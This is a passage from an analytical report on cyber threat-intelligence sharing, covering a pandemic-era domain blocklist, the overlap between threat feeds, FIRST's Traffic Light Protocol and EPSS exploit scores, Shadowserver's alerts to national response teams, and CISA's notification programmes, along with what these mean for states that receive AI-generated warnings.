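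The list also drifted from its purpose. Before the change to automated checks in April 2020, up to 73 per cent of its domains contained a word related to the pandemic. Over the whole period to 1 July, the share was 2.6 per cent, less than the 2.8 per cent that contained "whatsapp". In June the organisers introduced a tool that let members check domains themselves, but most had stopped taking part by then. The list was last updated in December 2020.

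### Whether the free list protected anyone

A free list helps only if it contains threats that other defences have not already dealt with. Bouwman and colleagues checked when other defenders had acted against each of the 46,832 domains. Registries and registrars, which run and sell domain names, can switch a domain off for everyone. Google Safe Browsing, which major browsers consult, can show a warning before the page opens. Before the coalition listed them, 58.4 per cent of the domains had already been switched off or flagged in one of these ways, compared with 25.1 per cent of the domains related to the pandemic.

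The list was therefore more useful per entry on the pandemic, the subject it was meant for. But the remaining 74.9 per cent of the pandemic-related domains is only about 900, while the remaining 41.6 per cent of the whole list is about 19,500. Most of the possible benefit therefore came from combining companies' data on ordinary fraud.

The list also reached users of Quad9, a free filtering service of the kind Paine describes, which refuses to look up malicious domain names. Before Quad9 adopted the coalition's list on 6 May 2020, it had blocked as few as 30 per cent of the listed domains. Afterwards it blocked almost all of them. APNIC's *DNS blocking in practice* (2026) describes how networks that serve schools and universities can use this kind of filtering, known as protective DNS.

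The researchers could not tell how many attacks this stopped. When they visited the 250 domains they had sampled, 71 per cent were already unavailable, and they recognised only 26 as abusive. Criminals may have hidden some of the sites from investigators or abandoned them. Blocking an abandoned domain protects nobody, so the 41.6 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the list's extra protection.

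The coalition's size did little to improve its coverage of pandemic-related threats. Between March and June 2020, the researchers found about three million domain names that contained a pandemic-related word. Ten or more products on VirusTotal flagged 610 of them, and the coalition's list included 535 of those, or 88 per cent. But this figure counts only threats that many companies already knew about. Between four and ten products flagged another 5,767 domains. If most of those were malicious, the coalition's true coverage was far lower.

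### Complementary feeds or a shared blind spot

Low overlap between feeds can mean that together they cover most threats or that they miss most of them. Ten feeds might each list 100 hostile addresses, with none in common. If there are 1,000 hostile addresses in the world, a subscriber to all ten feeds has every one. If there are 100,000, the same subscriber is missing 99 per cent. The overlap is zero in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell from it how much the feeds miss. Some entries may also be unique because they are wrong, since two producers seldom make the same mistake.

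Li and colleagues offer three reasons why feeds might differ, which can all be true at once. There may be too many malicious addresses and files for any one producer to sample more than a fraction, producers collect data in different ways, and attackers do not target everyone equally. Adding a few feeds will barely help if there are too many threats, but it can help a great deal if producers see different victims.

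Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. If the second catch includes 13 per cent of the marked fish, it probably contains about 13 per cent of all the fish. By the same reasoning, the larger commercial vendor would have covered about 13 per cent of the indicators on the customer's topics and the smaller one 1.3 per cent. There would have been about 26,000 indicators in total, and the two vendors together would have listed about 14 per cent of them.

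The estimate assumes that both vendors draw at random from the same pool, which they do not. If one watches Asian banks and the other European ministries, they will overlap less than chance predicts, and the true total will be lower than 26,000. If both copy the same public reports, the true total will be higher. The calculation still suggests that buying a second expensive service may leave most of the gap unfilled.

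Better tests use evidence from outside the feeds. The telescope test did this for scanning addresses and clearly indicated a shared blind spot, because even the nine feeds together missed 98 per cent of them. Bouwman and colleagues instead compared indicators for the same 22 attackers, which rules out the explanation that the vendors were following different groups, though one group may use separate addresses against victims in different countries. A recipient can also run its own test, as Li and colleagues propose, by recording the traffic on its network, investigating which incidents were real, and counting how many of those each feed would have caught.

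A feed can miss most of an attacker's indicators and still help stop the attack. An attacker may use fifty addresses, but a defender who blocks the one that contacts its network has stopped the intrusion. Two vendors could each know 4 per cent of an attacker's domains and both protect their customers well, if each knew the domains aimed at its own customers. None of the three studies measured how many intrusions the feeds prevented.

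The newer public STIX data that Jin and colleagues collected, which run to April 2023, also show little overlap between sources. But those data leave out paid services, and the commercial vendors' indicators date from 2018 or earlier. The 13 and 1.3 per cent figures may no longer hold, since vendors and attackers have had years to change their methods.

### Depending on one provider

A state with a single provider could not make most of these comparisons. It would see only the warnings it received and the attacks it happened to discover, and the provider would have no other list to check its own against. Free feeds can supply part of what is missing. They shared almost nothing with the paid services in 2018, so adding them would give a state mostly new material. Loading every feed into a firewall is a poor idea, though, because the errors add up too, and Li and colleagues doubt that it would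 improve coverage much. A state could use the free feeds to help its analysts investigate, and automatically block only what came from sources that had proved accurate on its own network.

A provider's location and customers affect which threats it finds and reports. Two of the organisations that Bouwman and colleagues interviewed had ended contracts because the vendor mostly covered other sectors, and a customer in Japan found the market too centred on the United States. Better AI analysis cannot fully make up for these gaps, since the system can only examine data that reaches it. If the provider has no sensors in the recipient's region, it may never see an attack that stays there. One interviewee also warned that a US-based vendor would never report on American spying. A state that depended on a foreign government's AI system should likewise expect no warnings about that government's spying,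 and perhaps none about its allies' spying.

The coalition's ten-product rule had the same weakness as the opinion score in the US feed. If a provider applied the rule to its AI-generated warnings, it would discard any threat that only its own system had found. Dropping all checks would send the system's mistakes to every recipient. The provider could instead attach evidence to each new finding, such as the malicious file or a record of what it did when run, so that a person or another tool could verify the finding without waiting for others to discover the same threat. Until a finding was verified, recipients could set their tools to raise an alarm and not block. Someone would still have to review the alarms, and the shortage reported in the interviews was of analysts' time.

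## FIRST, its sharing rules and its exploit forecasts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international association of teams that handle computer security incidents for governments, companies and universities. It maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, the labels that accompany many shared indicators, and publishes a daily forecast of which software flaws attackers will exploit. The forecast comes from a machine-learning model that the public cannot run or inspect, so it is a working example of sharing a model's output without sharing the model.

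### How a team joins

FIRST formed in 1990 in response to a security incident, the "Wank worm", according to FierceTelecom. By 2026 it had more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, 204 individual members and four associates, according to SecurityBrief UK.

To join FIRST, a team needs two existing member teams to sponsor it, whereas it can simply sign up for the US government's feed. The candidate must also assess itself against a maturity model for incident response and undergo a site visit. If anyone raises a question that the sponsor and candidate cannot settle, the application fails. A satisfactory visit does not guarantee admission, and FIRST's steering committee can admit a team regardless of what the visit found. Full members pay $2,800 a year, rising to $3,000 in 2027.

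FIRST's two-sponsor rule gives members some reason to trust a team they have never met. The COVID-19 coalition had to check submissions from strangers instead. But sponsorship is easier to get for teams that already know a member, and a new team in a country without members has to find both sponsors abroad.

FIRST also works with teams in poorer regions. It reported in March 2026 that, over two years, its two liaisons in Africa had supported 1,210 security professionals, run more than 50 initiatives across 33 countries and kept in contact with at least 70 response teams. It has since joined a programme with the German government and the Economic Community of West African States to build trust between the region's countries over cyber incidents. The liaison figures measure activity, not whether the teams now respond to warnings faster.

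In mid-2026 FIRST's policy group argued that AI would most harm organisations that cannot afford basic security. It said AI could also help them if knowledge, tools and expertise were broadly available. Sharing only an AI's outputs would meet only part of that condition, because it would supply some of the knowledge but not the tools.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Passing on a warning can embarrass a victim or tip off an attacker. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) lets the sender mark how far a warning may travel. The standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels, and AMBER has a stricter variant:

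| Label | Who else the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individual people who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Clients are people or organisations that receive security services from the recipient. A community can be as broad as all the security practitioners in a country or sector. Version 2.0 took effect in August 2022. It replaced the old WHITE label with CLEAR and introduced AMBER+STRICT, as HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol Standard Released After Five Years* explains. (HKCERT is Hong Kong's response team.)

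A sharing label can keep a correct and timely warning from the people who could act on it. Suppose a provider's AI system discovers that attackers are taking over a controller that runs waterworks pumps. The provider warns a national response team and marks the message AMBER+STRICT so that the attackers will not hear of it. The team knows which controllers to disconnect, but it owns no pumps and may not tell the waterworks without the provider's permission, so the pumps stay exposed while it waits for an answer. Under AMBER, the team could have told every waterworks it serves, while under RED the officer who read the message could not even have told the colleague on the next shift.

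The provider could avoid this by splitting the message. It could send the controller's model number and the advice to disconnect it under GREEN or CLEAR, and the name of the first victim under RED. A system that issues thousands of warnings would need a rule for doing this automatically, because a cautious default label would leave many recipients in the same position as the response team. In autumn 2026, FIRST published optional use cases to help people apply the labels in different situations.

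### Members that FIRST suspended

FIRST can suspend a member for reasons unrelated to how well it handles sensitive information. In September 2019, it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, after the United States blacklisted the company and cut it off from American components. FIRST said it had consulted widely, reviewed the changes to the US Export Administration Regulations and regretfully concluded that it had to suspend Huawei to comply. FierceTelecom quotes FIRST's plan to work with Huawei and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers the rules. TechNode (2019) reports that FIRST also called for incident response organisations to be free to cooperate. The same report lists Alibaba, another Chinese company, as a member, so FIRST did not suspend every Chinese company.

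The next case came in March 2022, when FIRST sent a letter temporarily suspending Kaspersky ICS CERT, a team belonging to a Russian antivirus company, according to *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022). The statement, dated 28 March, gives no reason. The most likely explanation is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun a month earlier. Kaspersky objected that the decision called into question the principle of trust on which the international community of experts depends.

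In the Huawei case, FIRST acted against its stated preference because of one country's law. A government or company that supplied AI-generated warnings could likewise be willing to continue but barred by its own country's export rules. A state that gave up advanced AI in exchange for warnings would therefore need a promise of supply that includes an exemption from those rules. Without one, the warnings could stop during a political crisis, when the state might face more attacks.

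Suspension does not close off everything that FIRST produces. Anyone can read what it publishes openly, including its exploit forecasts.

### A daily score for every published flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each software flaw in the CVE catalogue a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Users can download the whole list of scores each day for free, or have their software look up single entries.

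Defenders learn of more flaws than they can fix, so they need help choosing which to fix. In June 2026, FIRST projected about 66,000 new CVE entries for the year. Entries were running 46 per cent above its February forecast, and FIRST attributed the surge partly to AI. It also said that exploitable risk had stayed flat, which suggests that most of the extra entries add little danger, though defenders still have to sort through them.

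The model's builders train it on past data to predict whether any data partner saw an attempt to exploit a given flaw over a 30-day window. The partners are mostly security companies that can see attacks on many networks. F5 Labs, itself a partner, also names Cisco, AlienVault, Fortinet and GreyNoise. Failed attempts count too, so the score is not the probability of a successful break-in.

The model identifies traits that make exploitation more likely, using inputs that include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, mentions online and any publicly available exploit code. Version 4 added reports from hundreds of websites and the flaws that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, scans for. It also added detections from malware analysis and from software on individual computers to the exploitation record.

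*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes a much simpler first version, which could run in a spreadsheet and predicted whether a flaw would be exploited in the first year after its publication. It used logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Since version 2, the model has used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Version 5, the current one, went live on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws.

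The builders use the exploitation record to train the model but not to calculate the daily scores. Two flaws with the same public traits get the same score, even if partners saw attacks on one of them last week. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whose release history stops at version 3, gives two reasons. Scores that reacted to new attacks would reveal the partners' data, which some of them sell, and partners might stop contributing. Such scores would also mislead users, because a model that relied on recent sightings would treat a flaw nobody had seen exploited as nearly safe, even though the partners' sensors might have missed the attacks.

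FIRST publishes a percentile alongside each probability. GitHub (2024), which shows both in its database of security advisories, gives the example of a flaw with a score of about 0.905 at the 95th percentile. That flaw has roughly a 90 per cent chance of being exploited, and 95 per cent of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. Most flaws have scores near zero, so a flaw with a high percentile may still have only a modest probability of exploitation.

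A probability can also describe a whole machine. If a server has flaws with scores p₁ to pₙ, and exploitation of one has no effect on the others, the chance that attackers will try at least one somewhere is:

```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)
```

If three flaws have scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the probability that at least one will be exploited is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.16. This treats the three as independent, which is a rough assumption because an attacker who targets one flaw in a product may well try the others.

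### A severity cut-off against an EPSS cut-off

FIRST also developed the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A simple policy is to fix everything rated 7 or higher. EPSS's builders compare such policies on three measures:

```
effort     = flaws selected / all flaws
efficiency = selected flaws that attackers exploit / flaws selected
coverage   = selected flaws that attackers exploit / all flaws that attackers exploit
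```

Jay Jacobs co-chairs FIRST's EPSS group, and his company, Empirical Security, published his *Introducing EPSS v4*, which compares severity scores with EPSS on about 239,000 flaws. Selecting every flaw with a severity of 7 or higher picked out 50.7 per cent of them. About 6 per cent of the selected flaws were exploited (the efficiency, or precision), and the selection caught 74.6 per cent of all exploited flaws (the coverage). With EPSS, he could reach about the same coverage by selecting only 6 per cent of the flaws, and efficiency rose to 47 per cent.

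These percentages imply that attackers exploited about 9,000 of the flaws over the following 30 days, or 38 in every thousand. (The post also gives a figure of about 12,000 a month, which may include flaws without a severity rating.) For an organisation with a thousand unfixed flaws and the same mix, the choice looks like this:

| Policy | Flaws to fix | Of these, flaws that attackers exploit | Exploited flaws left unfixed |
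|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 7 or higher | 507 | 28 | 10 |
| EPSS, with the cut-off set for equal coverage | 60 | 28 | 10 |

A team that can fix twenty flaws a week would need about twenty-five weeks under the severity policy and three under the EPSS policy. The 30-day forecast would expire long before the team finished the longer list. Both policies leave ten exploited flaws open, so the organisation is equally safe once either list is finished. EPSS makes it safer by letting the team finish sooner or use the saved time to fix more flaws.

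An actual organisation's results would differ, because its software is not a random sample of the catalogue. The comparison also counts a flaw as exploited if any partner saw an attempt anywhere. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, which summarises a 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, reports that fewer than 5 per cent of exploits reach more than one organisation in ten. Most of the 28 would probably never affect this organisation, and EPSS has no information about its network to identify the ones that would.

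Version 5 probably does better than these figures suggest. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking test on May 2026 data in which version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. These results, like those in the example, come from a company that helps build the model and sells support for it, including hourly updates.

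The model also needs regular upkeep. FIRST planned to retrain it at least twice a year, yet Jacobs reported that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years. Attackers change their habits, and some data sources stop updating. A supplier of AI-generated warnings would also need to keep maintaining its model, and a state that received only the outputs could not do this itself.

### Scores that come too late

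*FORGE* (2026) cites a study by Parla which found that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the listing date does not show when exploitation began. But CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation, so a low score on that date means the forecast was still low after attacks had started. A high score on that date would be weak evidence that EPSS predicts exploitation, because the score might have risen only after the attacks became public and researchers released exploit code.

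FIRST replies that people should use EPSS only when they have no evidence of exploitation, and that any such evidence should override the score. On this view, Parla's comparison tests EPSS where nobody should be relying on it. A second defence is that if a thousand flaws each have a score of 0.02 and the scores are accurate, attackers will still exploit about twenty of them. The scores for those twenty will look wrong to anyone who examines only exploited flaws, so a fair test also has to count the flaws that attackers did not exploit.

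Both replies are reasonable, but they concede that EPSS is weak against new attacks. In the SharePoint case, attacks began at least a day before Microsoft released the patch. EPSS scores only flaws with a published entry, so it could not have given a warning that early. It also cannot score flaws in software that only one country uses, such as a local tax program, if nobody registers them in the catalogue. An AI system that finds flaws by examining the software itself could cover some of these cases.

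### Gaps in what the partners see

The model can learn only from attacks that its data partners notice. FIRST acknowledges that detection systems report only what people have programmed them to look for. Empirical Security similarly says that the data for a separate model of its own come mostly from monitoring network traffic and do not cover every exploit everywhere. Attacks that leave few traces in network traffic, or that occur in regions or industries where the partners have few customers, are therefore likely to be under-represented.

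The model might still give a high score to a flaw that a partner cannot see being exploited, because exploit code is public and similar flaws have attracted attackers elsewhere. A score that is too low is more likely if attackers in one region favour a kind of software that the partners rarely monitor. The model would then have few examples from which to learn that attackers exploit such flaws, and it would underestimate the probability for the countries that depend on that software.

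Comparing the scores with other rating systems does not settle how accurate they are. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four such systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Agreement was weak, and only five flaws appeared in every system's top hundred, according to a summary in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). Some disagreement is expected, because a severe flaw may not interest attackers. Still, such weak agreement means that an organisation's choice of system will largely decide what it fixes first. A government that told its hospitals to follow one system would be making a significant decision about their security.

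### Data that users cannot inspect

In 2022 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, criticised FIRST's description of EPSS as an "open" effort. Anyone could attend the meetings and question the few people with access to the code and data, but most members of the EPSS group had no access themselves. The critic, who belonged to the group, had no more information than a visitor to the website. In 2025 *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* still described the data, model and code as unshared, though the builders have published their general methods and results.

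FIRST says that several commercial partners asked it not to share their data. It says it wants to be more transparent, but considers producing accurate, free estimates more important. It tests the model by training it on data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This method is sound, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without the partners' records. The disagreement is over whether users should trust a test they cannot repeat so that FIRST can use data it might not otherwise get.

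Users can run a weaker test themselves, because FIRST keeps the scores for past days available. A national team could take the flaws that attackers tried to exploit on its country's networks last year, look up each one's score a week before the first attempt, and count how many were above the team's cut-off. This would measure coverage for that country, which the published averages cannot do. It would not measure efficiency, because the team would not know about attempts elsewhere or those its own sensors missed. A small country might also record too few exploited flaws for a reliable result.

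Better evidence of the scores' practical value is also missing. When FIRST wrote its FAQ, it had not formally collected any case studies of organisations using EPSS, and the published comparisons count flaws rather than break-ins. EPSS does show that a provider can give everyone a useful result from a model while keeping the model and its data private. But because everyone gets the scores, they cannot by themselves reward a state for restraint.

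## Daily alerts to national response teams

Unlike an EPSS score, which describes a flaw and is the same for everyone, an alert concerns one machine, so somebody has to find its owner and persuade them to fix it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that began in 2004, scans the internet every day for exposed and infected computers and sends national response teams free lists of those in their countries. This is the existing practice closest to giving states alerts without the tools that produce them.

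### How Shadowserver finds the machines

Most of the data comes from scanning. Shadowserver contacts about 3.7 billion internet addresses a day and tries 148 ports on each. A port is a numbered entry point that a program uses for one kind of service. About 381 million machines respond, often showing which software and version they run.

*Collaborative Response to Emerging Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Exposed Edge Devices* (Kijewski, 2025) describes three other methods. The foundation runs decoy computers that record attacks, and it runs samples of malicious software, often more than a million a day, to see what they do. It also takes over domain names that criminals used to control infected computers, so that those computers contact Shadowserver instead and it can record their addresses. This technique, called sinkholing, covers more than 400 families of malicious software.

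Police forces supply data too. In June 2026 they seized almost 30 million passwords and other credentials that criminals had stolen with a program called StealC, and Shadowserver passed on parts of the data so that defenders could find the infected computers.

Because the scans work from outside, a state doesn't have to install anything or report sightings it would rather keep secret. But a scan cannot find an intruder on an office computer behind a firewall, or a fraudulent email in someone's inbox.

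Shadowserver's scans never log in to a machine, and they avoid changing anything on it or collecting sensitive information they do not need. Shadowserver therefore often has to guess whether an owner has installed a patch, for example from the date on a file. Kijewski acknowledges that some protective measures are hard to detect from outside, so a report can list a machine that is already safe or omit one that is not.

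### What a national team receives

Shadowserver sorts its results by the country where each address appears to be. A national team gets all the results for its country, while a hospital or internet provider can subscribe to the results for its own addresses. By September 2025, the reports went to more than 9,000 organisations, including 201 national teams from 135 countries, which together covered 175 countries and territories. Police get data for particular investigations.

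The reports list machines that are exposed, badly configured, vulnerable or compromised. Together they contain about a billion entries a day, so even a small country's team needs software to sort them. Since October 2023 each entry has had a severity level to help with sorting. Some special reports go only to national teams, such as a March 2026 report on the domains of Tycoon 2FA, a criminal service for getting past two-step logins.

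Sorting addresses by country is inexact. Shadowserver (2025) calculated the share of Africa's addresses that belonged to direct subscribers at the end of 2024. The share was 44 per cent when it located addresses by the network that announced them, and 77 per cent when it used geographical databases. If a database puts an address in the wrong country, the alert goes to a team that has no authority over the address's owner.

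The next table uses the network method for 2021 and 2024. The 2025 figures come from Kijewski and seem to use the same method:

| Continent | End of 2021 | End of 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7% | 44% | 47% |
| Asia | 15% | 29% | 30% |
| Europe | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| North America | 53% | 59% | 76% |
| Oceania | 40% | 65% | 73% |
| South America | 6% | 33% | 41% |

These figures count the recipients of reports, whether or not they act on them. They leave out organisations that get the same data through their national team.

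The recipients pay nothing. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded the foundation's core services until March 2025 and has committed money to projects in Africa and the Indo-Pacific until March 2027. The foundation also receives grants and donations, including from the philanthropist Craig Newmark. Companies in its Alliance contribute money too, and get advance notice of new findings. Kijewski puts the value of the foundation's infrastructure at $30 million to $40 million. Few poor states could build an equivalent, but they have no contract obliging the donors to keep funding this one.

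### From the scan to the owner

In July 2023 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a device that lets staff reach their organisation's network from outside. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 July. Shadowserver wrote a scan for it the same day, sent out the addresses of vulnerable devices on 20 July, and improved the scan a day later after feedback from recipients. On 24 July a security company published working attack code, and Shadowserver's decoys recorded their first attempts to use the flaw. Owners who received the first report on 20 July had four days to act before those attempts.

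On 28 July a new scan found 691 devices on which attackers had already planted web pages for controlling them remotely. As in the SharePoint case, patching alone was not enough, so the owners needed a different alert and somebody who could clean the devices.

In another case, Shadowserver received a tip on 8 November 2024 that the management pages of Palo Alto Networks firewalls might have an unknown flaw. On 10 November, Shadowserver reported the exposed pages to their owners' teams. Owners could take the pages off the public internet without knowing what the flaw was. Palo Alto Networks confirmed the flaw on 14 November, and it entered the CVE catalogue on 18 November, the earliest date EPSS could have scored it.

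Suppose a clinic in West Africa has one of the vulnerable Citrix devices. Several things can keep an alert from reaching it. The scan may miss the device, or stop working when attackers adapt. After Shadowserver began scanning Cisco routers and switches for malicious code in October 2023, the attackers altered that code twice within three weeks, and Shadowserver had to change its scan each time.

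A country may also have nobody to receive the alert. Shadowserver's *ECOWAS Region* (2026) covers the twelve members of the Economic Community of West African States. Seven have national teams that subscribe to the daily reports, two have no defined national team, and the other three apparently have a team that does not subscribe.

A team that does subscribe has to load the data, pick out the urgent entries and work out whom to contact. Free software exists for the first two jobs, but Shadowserver has met national teams whose staff lacked the technical skill to use it. Finding the owner of an affected machine is harder to automate. A small clinic's IP address will usually lead only to its internet provider, which must look up the customer and pass the message on. If the provider ignores the team's emails, the alert doesn't reach the clinic.

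Some countries avoid this by having organisations register their addresses in advance. The United Kingdom and the Dominican Republic run early-warning services that match each day's data against the register and send alerts automatically. The clinic would still have to know that the service exists and sign up. It could also subscribe to Shadowserver directly, bypassing the national team.

Finally, the clinic has to read the message, believe it and act on it, and many device owners do not. Kijewski's scans were still finding the malicious code on Cisco devices in September 2025, almost two years after the first reports.

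Even small losses at each step add up. If an alert had to pass through five steps and 80% of alerts got through each one, only about a third would lead to a repair (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real rates are unknown for most countries and vary by flaw.

### What experiments with notices have found

Some owners repair a machine without any notice, and some machines disappear from the internet. Researchers measure the effect of notices by withholding them for a control group of vulnerable machines and comparing the repair rates.

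Cetin, Ganan and colleagues (2019), in *Tell me you fixed it*, followed 1,688 home customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose devices attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. Of those who received an email, 76 per cent fixed the problem, but so did over half of the customers nobody had contacted, so the email added at most about 25 percentage points. The provider quarantined another group, restricting their connection until they dealt with the device, and 87 per cent did so.

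Website owners are harder to reach. In one campaign, researchers found more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8 per cent) reached anyone. About 40 per cent of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, which comes to roughly 800 repairs, or about 2 per cent of the reports sent. The campaign had a statistically significant but marginal effect compared with the control group.

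Sending warnings through other channels has not solved this. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried again with more than 24,000 domains, and neither phone calls nor social media looked more promising than email. Spam filters stopped some of the messages. Some owners distrusted a stranger's warning, and others hesitated to fix the flaw even when they knew about it.

Who sends a notice seems to matter little. One experiment on websites that were spreading malware compared notices from an established anti-malware organisation, a university and an unknown individual, and found no evidence that the sender's reputation improved clean-up. Another tested three senders and three ways of framing the message on 581 compromised German websites. Any notice was better than none, and the differences between versions were minor.

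One experiment warned thousands of network owners about problems such as exposed industrial equipment, either through the contacts listed for each network or through national response teams. Detailed messages sent directly to the listed contacts worked best, though most of those contacted still took no action. Repeating the message produced no further repairs, which suggests that a daily report listing the same machine every morning would have most of its effect the first time. The experiment is about ten years old, however, and some national teams have automated their alerts since then.

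The largest improvement came from making the repair easier. Mirian (2023), in *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation*, redesigned notices to reduce system administrators' work, and the patch rate rose from 3 to 78 per cent. Earlier notices had arrived outside the administrators' normal patching schedule. Differences between the flaws or systems may explain part of the increase, but it is much larger than any effect of changing the sender.

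Publicity can help too. Owners fixed around 60 per cent of the machines affected by Heartbleed, a widely publicised flaw in encryption software, in about a month. In a randomised experiment on 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions, researchers sent half the firms a security rating that compared them with similar firms, and also published the ratings. The rated firms improved relative to the rest. This suggests that the prospect of looking worse than a competitor can motivate a company, though it might not motivate a public hospital.

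There is much less evidence comparing countries. Shadowserver publishes daily counts of vulnerable machines for every country, so a researcher could check how fast the count fell in each country after the same alert. But counts also fall when owners switch off old equipment, and they rise when a scan improves. Without a group that received no alert, the researcher would struggle to distinguish a country with a capable team from one whose internet providers often replace their customers' equipment.

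### Warnings to organisations about to lose their files

CISA's pre-ransomware notifications go to far fewer recipients and are much more urgent. Ransomware attackers often spend some time inside a network before they lock its files. Security researchers and companies that notice the intrusion in that time can tip off CISA, whose field staff contact the victim and explain what to do. If the victim is abroad, CISA asks that country's response team to pass on the warning.

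The agency can do this in less than an hour, according to SANS, a security training company that interviewed Dave Stern, who worked on the programme. It sent more than 1,200 notifications in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA shared 294 of the 2023 alerts with 27 partner countries. That is an average of about eleven per country, few enough that a foreign response team could handle each one by phone.

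The claimed results are impressive but hard to check. CISA credits the early alerts with preventing encryption at 154 healthcare organisations in 2023. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than 150 US healthcare organisations received a notification that year, so CISA may have counted nearly every warned organisation as a prevented attack. Stern estimated that more than 4,300 notifications since late 2022 had potentially avoided $9 billion in damage, or about $2 million each. Some of the attackers would have failed or given up anyway, and there was no control group to show how many. CISA could hardly create one, because it would have to leave some hospitals unwarned.

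The programme also appears to have depended on very few people. A blog post by the security vendor Rankiteo, *CISA’s Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative Faces Disruption After Key Staffer’s Departure* (2025), cites four unnamed sources who described Stern as the only CISA employee handling the notifications. They said he left on 19 December 2025 after refusing a transfer to another agency. If that is right, a single US personnel decision could have interrupted warnings to 27 other countries.

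### A list with deadlines

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list names flaws but not the machines that have them. Anyone can read it, but US federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a set date. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the list in 2021, justified the deadlines by noting that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4 per cent of all known flaws. They had begun using half of those within two days of disclosure, so even a two-week deadline comes too late for many of the attacks.

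Bitsight, which rates organisations' security by scanning them from outside, studied how quickly organisations fix flaws on the list. The Record reported a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. The list cannot explain the whole gap, because flaws that attackers are using also attract news coverage and urgent advice from the manufacturer. Even the shorter median gives attackers nearly six months to use a method that already works.

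The better evidence on deadlines comes from comparing organisations that must meet them with those that need not. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* reports that federal agencies were 63 per cent more likely to fix a listed flaw in time, and that 40 per cent of other organisations did so. If the first figure is relative to the second, the agencies' rate was about 65 per cent. Federal agencies also have larger security budgets than most organisations and get direct help from CISA, so the deadline probably accounts for only part of the difference.

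Organisations may be getting worse at fixing listed flaws. They fully fixed only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as quoted by Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws. In June 2026 CISA replaced its uniform approach with a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that one of CISA's reasons was that AI increases the number of flaws found and shortens the time attackers take to exploit them. The directive binds only federal agencies, though CISA encouraged others to follow it.

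### Obligation, specificity or capacity

These practices differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they do show that naming the exact machine in an alert is not enough by itself. The reports to website owners did that, and almost all went unread. The KEV list names no machines, yet organisations under no obligation to meet its deadlines still met 40 per cent of them. Detail helps mainly by saving work for a recipient who is already paying attention.

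Obligation helps, but the quarantine experiment leaves some doubt about how. Customers could release themselves from quarantine without proving that they had fixed anything, yet 87 per cent still made the repair. Losing normal internet access may have worked mainly because customers could not overlook it. A government deadline may work similarly, by moving a task to the top of an administrator's list and giving them a reason to ask for staff time.

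Capacity limits what warnings and deadlines can achieve. Bitsight found that technology companies fixed listed flaws fastest and that local governments and educational institutions were slowest, although all of them could read the same list. A school without a security employee will not meet a deadline just because the law sets one, and Mirian's results suggest that reducing the work may help such an institution more than a sterner warning.

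A foreign provider can make its alerts specific and easy to act on, but only a state's own government can require anyone there to act on them. Shadowserver recommends that West African governments require their agencies and critical infrastructure to fix critical flaws within 15 days, high-risk ones within 30 days and those that attackers are known to use within 14 days. These periods follow the older US directives. The governments would also need someone to check compliance, and the national response team is the obvious candidate.

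### Teams on paper and teams at work

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, counted 139 countries with operational response teams in its 2024 index, according to IT Pulse (2024). More than fifty countries had none. Shadowserver reports subscribing teams in 135 countries, though the two lists may include different countries. Those teams cover 175 countries and territories because some countries without a team rely on a neighbour's.

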